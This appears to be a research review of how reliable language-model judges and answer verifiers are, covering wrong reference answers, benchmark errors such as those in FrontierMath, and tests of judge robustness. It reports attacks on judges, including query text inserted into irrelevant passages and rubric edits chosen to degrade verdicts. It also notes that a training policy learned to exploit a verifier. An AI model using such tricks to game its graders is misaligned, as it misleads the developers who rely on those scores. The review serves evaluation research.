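Developers can also train only on questions whose answers are easy to check. Xu and colleagues trained two policies with the same verifier and tested them on hard-to-check questions. The policy trained on easy-to-check questions scored 53.0 per cent, compared with 58.6 per cent for the one trained on harder-to-check material. But half of the test questions came from the same collection as the second policy's training data, which probably gave it an advantage.

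Another option is to supply several references and accept a response that matches any of them. This reduces false negatives only if the references cover the forms that correct answers take. In open-ended text they rarely will. Fomicheva and Specia's four professional translations had an average similarity of only 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, even allowing for synonyms and paraphrases, so a fifth good translation would probably differ from all of them. Each reference also gives a wrong answer another chance to match. If one comparison passes a wrong answer with probability $f$, and the comparisons err independently, then $k$ references pass it with probability

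$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If each reference passes 2 per cent of wrong answers ($f$ = 2 per cent) and the errors are independent, five references would pass 9.6 per cent. In practice the errors would overlap, so the increase would be smaller. ACTA, the medical grader, in effect has hundreds of references for each question, and still passed many answers that mixed right and wrong diagnoses.

A second opinion from a judge limits the risk by leaving the rules' acceptances alone. The judge sees only the rejected responses, so it can't add false negatives, but it can't remove false positives either. Huang and colleagues measured the trade on the Skywork-OR1 questions:

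| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 12.3% | 1.2% |
| With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 9.7% | 4.6% |
| With Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 2.9% |
| With xVerify-3B | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| With general-verifier | 2.4% | 2.0% |

The last two are models trained to check answers, and they recovered most of the lost answers while accepting few additional wrong ones. But these figures come from ordinary responses, and a policy in training can find and repeat whatever wrong answers the judge accepts. One of Huang and colleagues' own verifiers did well on the same kind of test, yet a policy learned to exploit it. Even when errors are random, false positives may do more harm than false negatives. In a code-generation experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, two training runs had the same $J$ of 0.3, but the policy scored 16.0 when most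 errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 with no errors.

Removing the reference would prevent anchoring. Fomicheva and Specia recommend comparing translations directly with the original text, which requires bilingual raters. Agreement among their five bilingual raters was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.336, little better than among raters with different references. Language-model judges can become much less accurate without a reference. When Yan and colleagues withheld the reference answers, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8 to 78.9 per cent, and all but the smallest of the twelve models they tested did worse.

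## Wrong reference answers and what the judge follows instead

If the reference answer is wrong, a judge that follows it exactly will fail correct answers and pass any that repeat the error. More careful comparison with the reference can't prevent this, although it would fix the mistake when a judge fails a correct answer because of its notation or wording. To avoid repeating the reference's error, the judge has to rely on something else, usually what it learned in training.

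### The swapped-reference experiment

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested which of the two a judge follows when they conflict. They took about 3,450 questions from four collections: NQ-Open and PopQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and FreshQA (facts that may change over time). They replaced each reference answer with a false one. In a random swap, the replacement was another answer of the same type from the same collection. For example, when the question asked for the best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, "Joyce John II" replaced Gianluigi Buffon. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 supplied a realistic mistake, such as Jens Lehmann.

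A language model then wrote two candidate answers to each question, one stating the original answer and one stating the replacement. The table shows the verdict that follows from the reference for each of the four pairings of reference and candidate.

| Reference | Candidate names Buffon | Candidate names Joyce John II |
|---|---|---|
| Gianluigi Buffon (original) | Correct | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II (false) | Incorrect | Correct |

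A judge's accuracy under either reference is the average of two shares:

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{matching candidates passed} + \text{other candidates failed})$$

The accuracy gap is the judge's accuracy with the original references minus its accuracy with the false ones. A judge that only compared the candidate with the reference would have a gap of about zero.

Thirteen judges graded the candidates with the SimpleQA instructions. On random swaps in NQ-Open, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 97.6 to 64.2 per cent. Most drops on SciQ were larger. The last two columns below show how the judges graded SciQ answers against the false references. A judge that always followed the reference would pass none of the original answers and all of the false ones.

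| Judge (SciQ, random swaps) | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, false reference | Original answers passed, false reference | False answers passed, false reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.5% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 57.9% | 30.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 76.9% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 8.8% | 18.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3% | 58.3% | 76.0% | 92.7% |
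| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 16.1% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 25.4% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 8.2% | 98.8% |

Lee and colleagues describe the failure as disregarding the reference, but this fits some judges better than others. GPT-4o failed most answers of both kinds, and a judge that failed everything would score 50 per cent. It seems to have required an answer both to match the reference and to be true. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to ignoring the reference, since it passed about three-quarters of the original answers even though they contradicted it. The small thinking version of Qwen-3 usually accepted an answer if either the reference or its own knowledge supported it. It was only slightly more accurate than the non-thinking version, but the two made nearly opposite mistakes.

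### Whether more capable judges do better

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capability does not remove the problem, though their evidence is mainly about model size. On random swaps in NQ-Open, the gap was larger for Qwen-2.5-32B than for Qwen-2.5-7B (30.4 and 23.7 points), and larger for Qwen-3-30B than for Qwen-3-4B (28.9 and 23.7 points).

GPT-5's largest drop in any of the eight tests (four collections, two kinds of swap) was 2.8 points, which contradicts the paper's statement that all judges suffered substantial drops. The thinking version of Qwen-3-30B also did much better than the ordinary one. On random swaps, its gap was 7.2 points on NQ-Open and 13.8 on SciQ, compared with 28.9 and 49.3 for the ordinary version. Size also helped among the thinking models, as the 4-billion-parameter version had gaps of 14.6 and 40.0 on the same collections.

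These results suggest that making a model larger does not by itself fix the failure, but training it to reason before it answers may largely fix it. The evidence for the benefit of reasoning is limited to three reasoning models. The thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen-3 also differ in their training, so the reasoning itself may not explain the whole improvement.

Asking an ordinary model to write out its reasoning did not have the same effect. When GPT-4o had to explain each verdict first, its gap on plausible swaps in SciQ shrank from 22.0 to 17.8 points, but its gap on random swaps grew from 48.7 to 66.2.

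### Evidence that the judge's own knowledge is the cause

Lee and colleagues tested whether judges do badly with false references only because they cannot follow instructions about an odd question. They took questions where the judge's own answer differed from the original reference and used that answer as the replacement. On NQ-Open the gap almost disappeared, so judges could apply a replaced reference well enough when it matched their own answer.

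This result is also hard to explain by the judges' beliefs alone. If beliefs decided verdicts, the judges should have been less accurate with the original reference, because they disagreed with it. But accuracy was nearly the same with both references. Perhaps the judges had been guessing on these questions and so accepted the reference easily. Many of their own answers were also close to the original, such as "secularism" where the reference had "separationism", so the conflict was milder than when the reference was swapped at random.

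Two further comparisons support the idea that firm knowledge matters more than disagreement alone. Replacing a person's name with a famous one, such as Elizabeth II, produced a larger gap than replacing it with an obscure one. A judge has enough information about Elizabeth II to rule her out as a goalkeeper, but it may have none that rules out an obscure person. In FreshQA, the gap was smaller for facts that change quickly, on which a model's knowledge is less reliable, than for stable ones.

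Lee and colleagues also read 50 of GPT-4o's explanations from cases where writing an explanation had changed a correct verdict to an incorrect one. All 50 appealed to outside knowledge. In one, the reference and the candidate both named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, but GPT-4o wrote that the enemy should be Shere Khan and marked the answer wrong. The explanations show how these reversals happened, but the sample excludes cases where reasoning helped.

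### Whether ignoring a false reference is a fault

Lee and colleagues treat every departure from the reference as an error, and there are good reasons to want a judge that follows it. Facts change after a model's training ends, and the right answer can differ between countries. Some tests use made-up facts to check whether a model can work from the information it receives. In these cases, a judge that relies on what it learned in training will mark good answers wrong.

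The SimpleQA instructions define a correct answer by the reference but don't cover references that seem false, so a judge that didn't accept "Bing Russell" broke no explicit rule. Another version of the prompt included an instruction to use only the reference and ignore the judge's own knowledge. With that instruction, GPT-4o's gap on random swaps in SciQ fell from 48.7 to 34.1 points. The remaining gap is harder to defend because the prompt explicitly ruled out overriding the reference. Adding worked examples that graded "Joyce John II" as correct when the reference named him made almost no difference on SciQ.

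If the reference is wrong because the developer made a mistake, though, a judge that doesn't follow it may be closer to what the developer wants. GPT-4o did not pass most false answers, but it also failed 85.5 per cent of the original, correct answers. In a real benchmark the second error usually matters more, since a good model will give the right answer far more often than it will repeat the reference's mistake. In training, failing both answers is still less harmful than following the reference, because the question then has no effect on the policy. Following the reference would reward the false answer whenever it appeared.

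A rough calculation shows when a judge should prefer its own answer. Suppose that the reference is wrong with probability $w$, that the judge's own answer is wrong with probability $j$, and that the two err independently. The judge will be mistaken in opposing a correct reference with probability $(1-w)\,j$, and right in opposing a wrong one with probability $w\,(1-j)$. The second is larger only if

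$$w > j$$

If 5 per cent of references are wrong and the judge answers 20 per cent of the questions wrongly, the reference is right and the judge wrong on 19 per cent of questions, and the reverse is true on 4 per cent. A judge that objected whenever it disagreed with the reference would be wrong almost five times as often as it was right. It can do better by objecting only when it is sure, and the results for famous names and stable facts suggest that judges already do this to some extent. The swap experiment can't show whether they are selective enough, because the substituted references were false by design, so objecting to one was never a factual mistake.

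*Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a judge followed an incomplete reference and failed a correct answer. An olympiad problem asks for all pairs of positive integers $(m,n)$ for which $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The reference lists only (2,1), (3,1), (1,2) and (1,3), but (9,2) is also a solution, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 answered with a general condition that covers every solution, $m^2+n^2=5(mn-1)$. GPT-5 mini, the judge, had instructions to treat the reference as always correct, and it failed the answer. Omni-Judge, an older judge that came with the benchmark, passed it.

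Omni-Judge's verdict was right, but that is a poor reason to prefer it, because a judge that often misreads the reference will sometimes be right by accident when the reference is wrong. Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the two judges disagreed. In 14 cases, the question or reference was faulty. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4 per cent of the time, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent.

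### How often benchmark references are wrong

There is no single rate of wrong references, and published figures often count them together with other faults. Of the 14 faulty cases that Ballon and colleagues found, 11 had a wrong or incomplete reference and three had a badly posed question. They did not check every reference, and the 11 per cent is a share of the disagreements in their sample, where faults are probably more common than in the benchmark as a whole.

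They did check whether a reader could solve each of the 4,428 questions in that benchmark, Omni-MATH, and whether a judge could verify the answer. They marked 247, or 5.6 per cent, as unsuitable for ordinary matching. Some of these had correct reference answers that were useless for matching. One question asked for the perimeter of a figure that was missing from the text. GPT-5's response was a request for the figure, and Omni-Judge marked it wrong because it did not give the reference answer, 23. Another question asked for an estimate and awarded points for closeness. GPT-5's estimate should have earned 18.44 points out of 20, but the judge compared it with the exact value and marked it wrong.

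FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a more striking example because expert mathematicians wrote and vetted it. When Epoch AI released the benchmark, it reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems, though its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the original estimate as 7 per cent. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them.

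The final figure was higher still, at 42 per cent of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). The update of 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The share of wrong reference answers is below 42 per cent, perhaps far below, because problems can have other errors. The earlier 7 per cent estimate included ambiguous questions and faulty checking programs as well as wrong answers. One known error was a nonsensical formula in the text of a public example problem, which the problem's author acknowledged in a discussion of the post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors corrected in the update as "small but critical" but gives no breakdown.

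All the models scored higher on the corrected version of FrontierMath, and their ranking stayed similar. This would be expected if many of the faults had made models lose marks for good solutions, though a misleading question can do this as easily as a wrong reference answer. A program marks FrontierMath by running the code each model submits, so there is no judge to notice when a reference answer looks wrong.

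Wrong references, like rejections over format, account for a larger share of recorded failures as models improve. For example, a benchmark might have wrong references for 5 per cent of its questions, spread evenly, and a model might answer 90 per cent of all the questions correctly. If the judge always followed the reference and none of the model's mistakes matched a wrong one, nearly a third of the recorded failures would be correct answers.

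### References that the judge writes itself

When no one has written a reference, a developer can have the judge answer the question first and use its answer as the reference. The quality of the reference then depends entirely on the judge. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied the link between answering and judging in 11 models.

They first had the models judge answers without a reference and separated the questions that each judge could answer from those it could not. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 88.75 per cent on the first group and 32.74 per cent on the second. The other ten judges also scored lower on the second group.

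Lin and colleagues point out that much of that difference is unrelated to the judge's knowledge. Questions the judge gets wrong tend to be hard for the models it is judging too, so fewer of their answers are correct. F1 falls when correct answers are rare, even if the judge behaves the same way. A judge that passes 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones has an F1 of 0.91 when 80 per cent of the answers are correct, but 0.58 when only 20 per cent are. All 11 judges also passed more answers than were correct, by 11 to 22 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, and this leniency does most damage where most answers are wrong. After allowing for these effects, Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's ability to answer a question and its ability to judge other answers to it.

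Giving the judge its own answer as a reference raised the correlation by 0.35 on average. Lin and colleagues see this as useful for choosing judges, because a developer could pick the model that answers best. But a stronger correlation doesn't mean better judging. A judge that holds strictly to its own answer will grade correctly when that answer is right. If the answer is wrong, though, the judge will fail every correct response and pass any response that shares its mistake, and models often make the same mistakes. Without a reference, the judge might have changed its mind after reading a good argument for the right answer.

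### Using a reference and matching it

Good references do help judges, and the instructions for using them make a large difference. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested this on open-ended tasks such as following instructions and writing summaries. In their view, several earlier studies that gave judges references, including *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025), covered too narrow a range of tasks and judges. Their experiment used 11 judges and five datasets in which people had chosen the better of two responses. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge agreed with the people, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

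| Prompt | Reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic comparison | None | 72.3% |
| Detailed criteria | None | 73.7% |
| Older reference prompt | The judge's own answer | 73.3% |
| Older reference prompt | GPT-4o's answer | 74.0% |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o's answer | 77.7% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o's answer | 79.1% |

Under the older prompt, which gave little guidance on how to use the reference, replacing the judge's own reference answer with one from the stronger GPT-4o added only 0.7 points. Changing the instructions while keeping GPT-4o's answer added up to another 5.1 points. Some of this gain may come from the criteria RefEval also lists, such as factual accuracy and brevity, rather than from better use of the reference. But the reference-free prompt with similar criteria reached only 73.7 per cent, so the criteria alone can't explain the improvement.

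The RefEval prompt has the judge decide which response follows the instruction better, using the reference to check facts and as an example of a successful answer. The RefMatch prompt has the judge "determine which output demonstrates closer similarity to the reference" in meaning and style. RefMatch anchors the judge to the reference by design, yet it scored only 1.4 points lower than RefEval on average and higher than every prompt without a reference.

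The test probably explains the small difference as much as the prompts do. The judge only chose between two responses, and the better one will often be more like a good reference. A correct response that took a different approach would lose only if the other response looked more like the reference. RefEval also anchors the judge somewhat, because it discourages content that goes beyond the reference. The two prompts might differ more if the judge marked single answers right or wrong, or on a dataset where the better response was usually less like the reference.

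Weaker judges gained the most from RefEval. Llama-3-8B rose from 60.1 per cent with the basic prompt to 77.5 with RefEval, while Llama-3.1-70B rose only from 85.2 to 85.9. Qwen-2.5-14B did slightly worse with RefEval (82.4 per cent) than with the detailed prompt without a reference (83.3 per cent). This fits the earlier calculation that a reference is worth following when it is wrong less often than the judge.

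Shi and colleagues also varied the quality of the references in a training experiment. They first trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the reference answers, then trained it further on its own judgments of which of its responses were better. When the references came from DeepSeek-V3, a strong model, using them in the judging stage raised the final score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, from 67.5 to 73.1. When they came from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the score rose less, from 42.6 to 44.4. On Arena-Hard, a second test, the weaker references produced the larger gain, from 41.7 to 58.3, compared with 53.8 to 58.7 for the stronger ones. A mediocre reference can therefore still improve a judge, but these references were ordinary model answers, not deliberately false ones like those in the swap experiment.

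## Whether language-model judges respond to content or to wording

A good answer usually contains the words a grader expects, so a judge that checked only for those words would often be right. Researchers test what a judge relies on by inserting the expected words into text with no useful content. They also reverse the meaning of a response or a criterion and check whether the verdict changes.

### Search queries inserted into irrelevant text

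Developers of search engines need to know which passages answer a query, and some now ask language models to label them. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, compared nine models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI with professional human assessors on 4,222 passages. The scale had four labels:

- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query.
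- 1: it seems related but does not answer the query.
- 2: it has some answer, perhaps an unclear one.
- 3: it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer.

The researchers tried three prompts. A basic one gave little more than this scale, another asked for an explanation before the label, and the last asked how useful the passage would be to someone writing a report.

The best models agreed with the assessors about as well as people had agreed with one another in earlier studies, but most were more generous. The assessors gave 33 per cent of the passages a 2 or 3, while GPT-4 with the basic prompt gave 53 per cent those scores. Passages that GPT-4 wrongly labelled relevant contained 80 per cent of the query's words on average, compared with 69 per cent for those it rightly rejected. The other eight models showed the same pattern. This alone doesn't prove that the shared words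 caused the errors, because passages that share more words with a query also tend to be closer to answering it.

Alaofi and colleagues therefore added query words to irrelevant passages. For each of the 53 queries in one of their two collections, they made a nonsense passage of 100 random words. For each combination of model and prompt, they also took 50 real passages that both the model and the assessors had judged irrelevant. They inserted either the whole query at a random point in each passage or its separate words at scattered points, which left the correct label at 0.

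With the basic prompt, GPT-4 gave the top label to about 26 per cent (roughly 14) of the 53 nonsense passages that contained the whole query. It made fewer such errors with the other two prompts, or when the query's words were scattered. GPT-4o was the most resistant model, particularly to nonsense.

All the models made more errors on real passages, but GPT-4's were milder. It mostly labelled these passages 1, which is defensible for a sensible passage that now includes the query. Researchers also often reduce the scale to two categories, and a 1 would still count as irrelevant.

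Models that agreed better with the assessors tended to make smaller errors on the altered passages, with a correlation of −0.68 across combinations of model and prompt. The basic prompt was an exception: it performed well on ordinary passages but was much more vulnerable to the alterations. As with ACTA, the medical grader, high agreement on ordinary material did not guarantee resistance to tricks.

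Alaofi and colleagues also opened each passage with a claim that it was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer. The larger models, except Command-R+, gave every nonsense passage with this claim a 0. GPT-4's errors therefore came from something about the query itself, not from a general tendency to accept what a passage claims.

A later experiment suggests that a judge can rate a passage too highly even when the passage does not contain the query's exact words. Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, inserted queries in eight languages into passages and had two newer open models label the passages for relevance. The table shows the rates of false positives, which are passages that the model rated too highly.

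| Judge | No insertion | Query in English | Query in one of seven other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22% | 27% | 25–31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 38% | 30–36% |

Queries in Arabic or Thai had a similar effect to English ones, despite sharing almost no words with them. The judges probably recognised the topic of the inserted phrase and gave credit for it, which a program that matched words could not do. The error resembles the one at Edgenuity, where naming a relevant term earned marks, except that these judges match meaning instead of spelling. Verifiers used in training can also mistake a response on the right topic for one that meets a criterion. The baselines in the paper's text are three points lower than those in the table, so the effect may be slightly larger than it appears here.

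In *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o not to give the top label to passages with random or unrelated content. With this warning, inserted text misled the model less often, but its labels overall were further from those of human assessors.

### Reversed answers and reversed criteria

A relevance judge applies one general scale to every passage, whereas a rubric grader must decide whether a response does exactly what a specific criterion describes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested rubric grading with criteria from the medical benchmark HealthBench.

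The researchers drew 500 conversations and one criterion for each. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and one meant to violate it, and the researchers checked the pairs by hand. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then judged each answer separately. It correctly returned "met" for the first answer and "not met" for the second in only 37.7 per cent of the 493 valid pairs.

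That figure looks worse than the judge's performance on individual answers, because a pair counts as a success only if both verdicts are right. If a judge passes satisfying answers with probability $a$ and fails violating ones with probability $b$, and its errors are independent, it gets both right with probability

$$a \times b$$

If its errors were independent, a judge with 90 per cent accuracy on both satisfying and violating answers would judge both answers correctly in only 81 per cent of pairs. According to the published counts, Qwen passed 59.4 per cent of the satisfying answers and failed 60.4 per cent of the violating ones, so it was right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The table compares its results with those expected from independent errors at those rates.

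| Verdicts on the two answers | Observed | Expected from independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 37.7% | 35.9% |
| Both wrong | 17.8% | 16.0% |
| "Met" both times | 21.7% | 23.5% |
| "Not met" both times | 22.7% | 24.5% |

The judge repeated its verdict slightly less often than independent errors predict. If the wording of the criterion largely fixed the verdict, the judge would have repeated it more often than that. The result therefore looks more like a judge that makes many mistakes on each answer than one that ignores the answer and reacts to the criterion. The criterion could still have some influence, hidden by differences in how clearly the answers contrasted.

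The judge may not have caused all of the mistakes. Mistral-7B could have written a "violating" answer that partly met the criterion, and no physician marked the pairs. Some HealthBench criteria also describe faults, so an answer "satisfies" them by being bad. A writer or judge that lost track of this would get both verdicts backwards. Bagaria and colleagues also ran all their models at a temperature of 1.0, which makes the output vary between runs, and they did not measure how often Qwen changed its verdict on identical input.

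In the second test, they kept the answer the same and had Mistral-7B reverse the criterion. The same judge changed its verdict in 16.8 per cent of 1,000 cases when the answers came from Gemma, and in 32.2 per cent when they came from Llama. Any change counted as a success, whether or not the original verdict was right.

In nearly all the failures, Qwen returned "not met" for both versions of the criterion. It did so in 82.4 per cent of the Gemma cases and 64.7 per cent of the Llama cases, and it hardly ever returned "met" for both. Whether two "not met" verdicts are a mistake depends on how the reversal was worded. Suppose the original criterion is that the response advises the user to see a doctor. If the reversed version is "does not advise the user to see a doctor", every response meets one of the two, so one of the verdicts must be wrong. If it is "advises the user not to see a doctor",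 a response that never mentions doctors meets neither, and both verdicts are correct.

Such silences were probably common, since the answers came from small models and the judge marked most of the original criteria as unmet (at least 86 per cent for Gemma). Bagaria and colleagues inspected the reversed criteria to confirm that the meaning had changed, but a criterion and its reversal can both be false of the same answer. The low rates of reversal are therefore weaker evidence against the judge than the first test, where one answer in each pair was meant to meet the criterion.

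### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from only the text of the criterion, without the conversation or the answer. It reached a balanced accuracy of 80 to 88 per cent, depending on which of four models had written the answers. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on "met" and "not met", so always guessing the more common verdict scores 50 per cent. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because, for Gemma's answers, always guessing the more common verdict is right 89.4 per cent of the time, compared with 82.6 per cent for the classifier.

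Bagaria and colleagues infer that the wording of rubrics carries a signal about the verdict, and they worry that judges may be using it in place of the answer. But some criteria are easier to meet than others. Most answers will satisfy "uses clear language", and few will satisfy "states the correct starting dose". If 90 per cent of answers met half the criteria and 10 per cent met the other half, a classifier that could tell the two kinds of criteria apart would predict the verdict correctly 90 per cent of the time, even if the judge never made a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that difficulty could explain the association, and they present the reversal tests as a way to separate the two explanations. Those tests show that the judge is unreliable, but not that it takes its verdicts from the rubric.

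Researchers met the same problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier that sees only the second sentence can often predict the label. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, edited the first sentence, the context, so that the correct label changed. They found that a model given both sentences did use the context. The broader *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) found that models sometimes rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and the data. If a judge's verdict can be predicted from half the input, that is a reason to test the judge, but it does not establish how the judge reached the verdict.

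Bagaria and colleagues also claim that the signal is spread across the meaning of the criteria, not just their keywords, but their own word analysis makes this doubtful. A classifier that uses only weighted word counts also beat the constant guess, and words such as "fail" appeared more often in criteria with "not met" verdicts. This could again reflect difficulty, since a good answer should get "not met" on a criterion that begins "fails to mention".

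### Tests with stronger judges

A 7-billion-parameter model is a weak judge by current standards, and HealthBench's own grader is the much larger GPT-4.1. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar reversed-answer test on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. A language model rewrote responses from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS, so that they clearly broke the rubric or deserved the opposite label. On average, the judges gave the right verdict on 63.3 per cent of the HarmBench rewrites and 50.0 per cent of the FORTRESS rewrites.

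These scores are close to Qwen's, but each test used only about ten responses, and individual judges ranged from 30 to 80 per cent. The rewriting model may also have avoided producing the harmful text that some reversals required. In another test, where people corrected most of the altered material by hand, three of the four judges caught 87.5 per cent of the violations planted in 16 records of AI agents at work. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.5, used in place of Sonnet, caught 69 per cent. The contrast suggests that poor test items could explain some of the low scores, though the tasks also differed.

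Changes to layout, such as extra blank lines, seemed to affect the same judges. Their average accuracy on HarmBench was 50 to 62 per cent afterwards. But they scored only 68 per cent when they graded unaltered responses several times, so ordinary error and inconsistency accounted for much of the apparent effect.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, built this comparison into their method. They reversed the numbers on a scoring scale without changing the criteria, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst. A judge that follows the descriptions should give $6-s$ where it previously gave $s$. To allow for inconsistency, they measured

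$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}}$$

where $A_{\text{repeat}}$ is the share of scores that stay the same when the judge repeats the original task, and $A_{\text{reversed}}$ is the share that match after the reversed scores are converted back.

On news summaries, GPT-5.4 matched its original scores 86.2 per cent of the time on a repeat run and 81.9 per cent under the reversed scale, a drop of only 4.3 points. GPT-4o-mini's agreement fell from 90.1 to 65.2 per cent. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, $\Delta$ exceeded 2 points in 30 of the 35 combinations. The numbers on the scale therefore influence most judges, but most scores still followed the scale's meaning. Qwen's apparent inability to follow a reversed criterion may not extend to these larger models, although a renumbered scale is easier to follow than a negated medical requirement.

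### How small edits can matter when reversals do not

Although judges often miss a reversed criterion, *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that small edits to a rubric can make them less accurate. Edits that preserved a judge's accuracy on a validation benchmark reduced its accuracy on other data by up to 27.9 percentage points, an effect the researchers call preference drift. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments in full in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*. In the worst case, where Qwen3-14B had to choose the less harmful of two responses, the edits raised its agreement with human choices from 68.6 to 70.6 per cent on the benchmark but lowered it from 82.6 to 54.7 per cent on the other dataset.

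The edited rubrics looked sound, and both people and language models tended to prefer them to the originals in blind comparisons. But the edits had changed the emphasis. One rubric put so much weight on brevity that the judge chose a bare answer over one with a useful explanation. Under another, saying little counted as the safest course, even for harmless questions. Models trained on the judges' choices learned the same habits.

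Ding and colleagues searched for edits that would do this damage, so a developer should not expect a 27.9-point loss from routine revision. When they refined rubrics only to improve benchmark accuracy, accuracy on other data fell by at most about 5 points, and in the case above it rose to 85.0 per cent.

This search explains much of the contrast with the reversed criteria. Bagaria and colleagues wrote one reversal for each criterion and averaged the results, while Ding and colleagues kept the most harmful edits from a large number of candidates. The tasks also differed. When a judge compares two responses of similar quality, a slight change in emphasis can decide which one wins, and it will shift many close decisions in the same direction. Such a change is less likely to alter the verdict on a single answer that clearly fails a criterion. A judge could also follow a rubric's general emphasis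 on caution or brevity while misreading the exact condition in one criterion.

A judge can both change its verdict after harmless edits and fail to change it after meaningful ones. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two separate measures, neither of which limits the other. Invariance is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same, and sensitivity is the share of meaningful edits after which it changes. A judge that always returns the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has perfect sensitivity and no invariance.

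Chen and colleagues tested seven language-model judges on whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Three people independently decided which edits made a claim stronger or broader. Each judge's cut-off was set so that at least 90 per cent of harmless edits left its verdict unchanged. On average, 94.5 per cent of harmless edits left the verdict unchanged, but the judges detected only 31.9 per cent of the edits that made a claim stronger or broader. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1 per cent. The strict cut-off lowers these detection rates somewhat, and the edits often changed only a word or two. The judges detected 44.5 per cent of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", but only 21.0 per cent of those that removed a hedge such as "may".

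## The same responses judged with and without a rubric or reference answer

The judges that missed reversed criteria and strengthened claims might have made the same mistakes without a rubric. Few studies compare judges with and without a rubric or reference answer on responses edited to exploit it. The most direct comparison uses ComplexEval, a benchmark from *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

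### The ComplexEval comparison

Li and colleagues took 1,056 pairs of responses from an existing collection covering 12 kinds of task, including coding, translation and open questions. One response in each pair was known to be better. Six judges scored every response separately, and a judge was right about a pair if it gave the better response the higher score. Differences of up to half a point counted as ties. The judges scored the responses first with no aid, then with a reference answer, then with a rubric.

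A language model then edited the weaker response in each pair. One set of edits borrowed some of the reference's wording and structure, while another added superficial touches meant to satisfy the rubric. The model was told not to change the substance, so the other response should still have won. The judges scored the edited pairs with and without the rubric or reference that the edits targeted. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, with the average of the six judges in the last row.

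| Judge | Unaltered, no aid | Unaltered, reference | Unaltered, rubric | Edited towards reference, no aid | Edited towards reference, reference | Edited towards rubric, no aid | Edited towards rubric, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.14 | 69.81 | 66.89 | 60.94 | 60.47 | 65.01 | 64.42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.24 | 73.98 | 69.78 | 59.72 | 58.06 | 67.20 | 66.32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.52 | 70.64 | 70.80 | 56.72 | 56.53 | 63.64 | 63.53 |
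| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 68.62 | 72.62 | 70.30 | 62.10 | 60.95 | 68.67 | 66.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 72.32 | 72.89 | 72.72 | 64.31 | 59.81 | 71.47 | 69.26 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 73.58 | 76.33 | 74.15 | 64.90 | 63.90 | 71.25 | 71.11 |
| Average | 69.7 | 72.7 | 70.8 | 61.4 | 60.0 | 67.9 | 66.9 |

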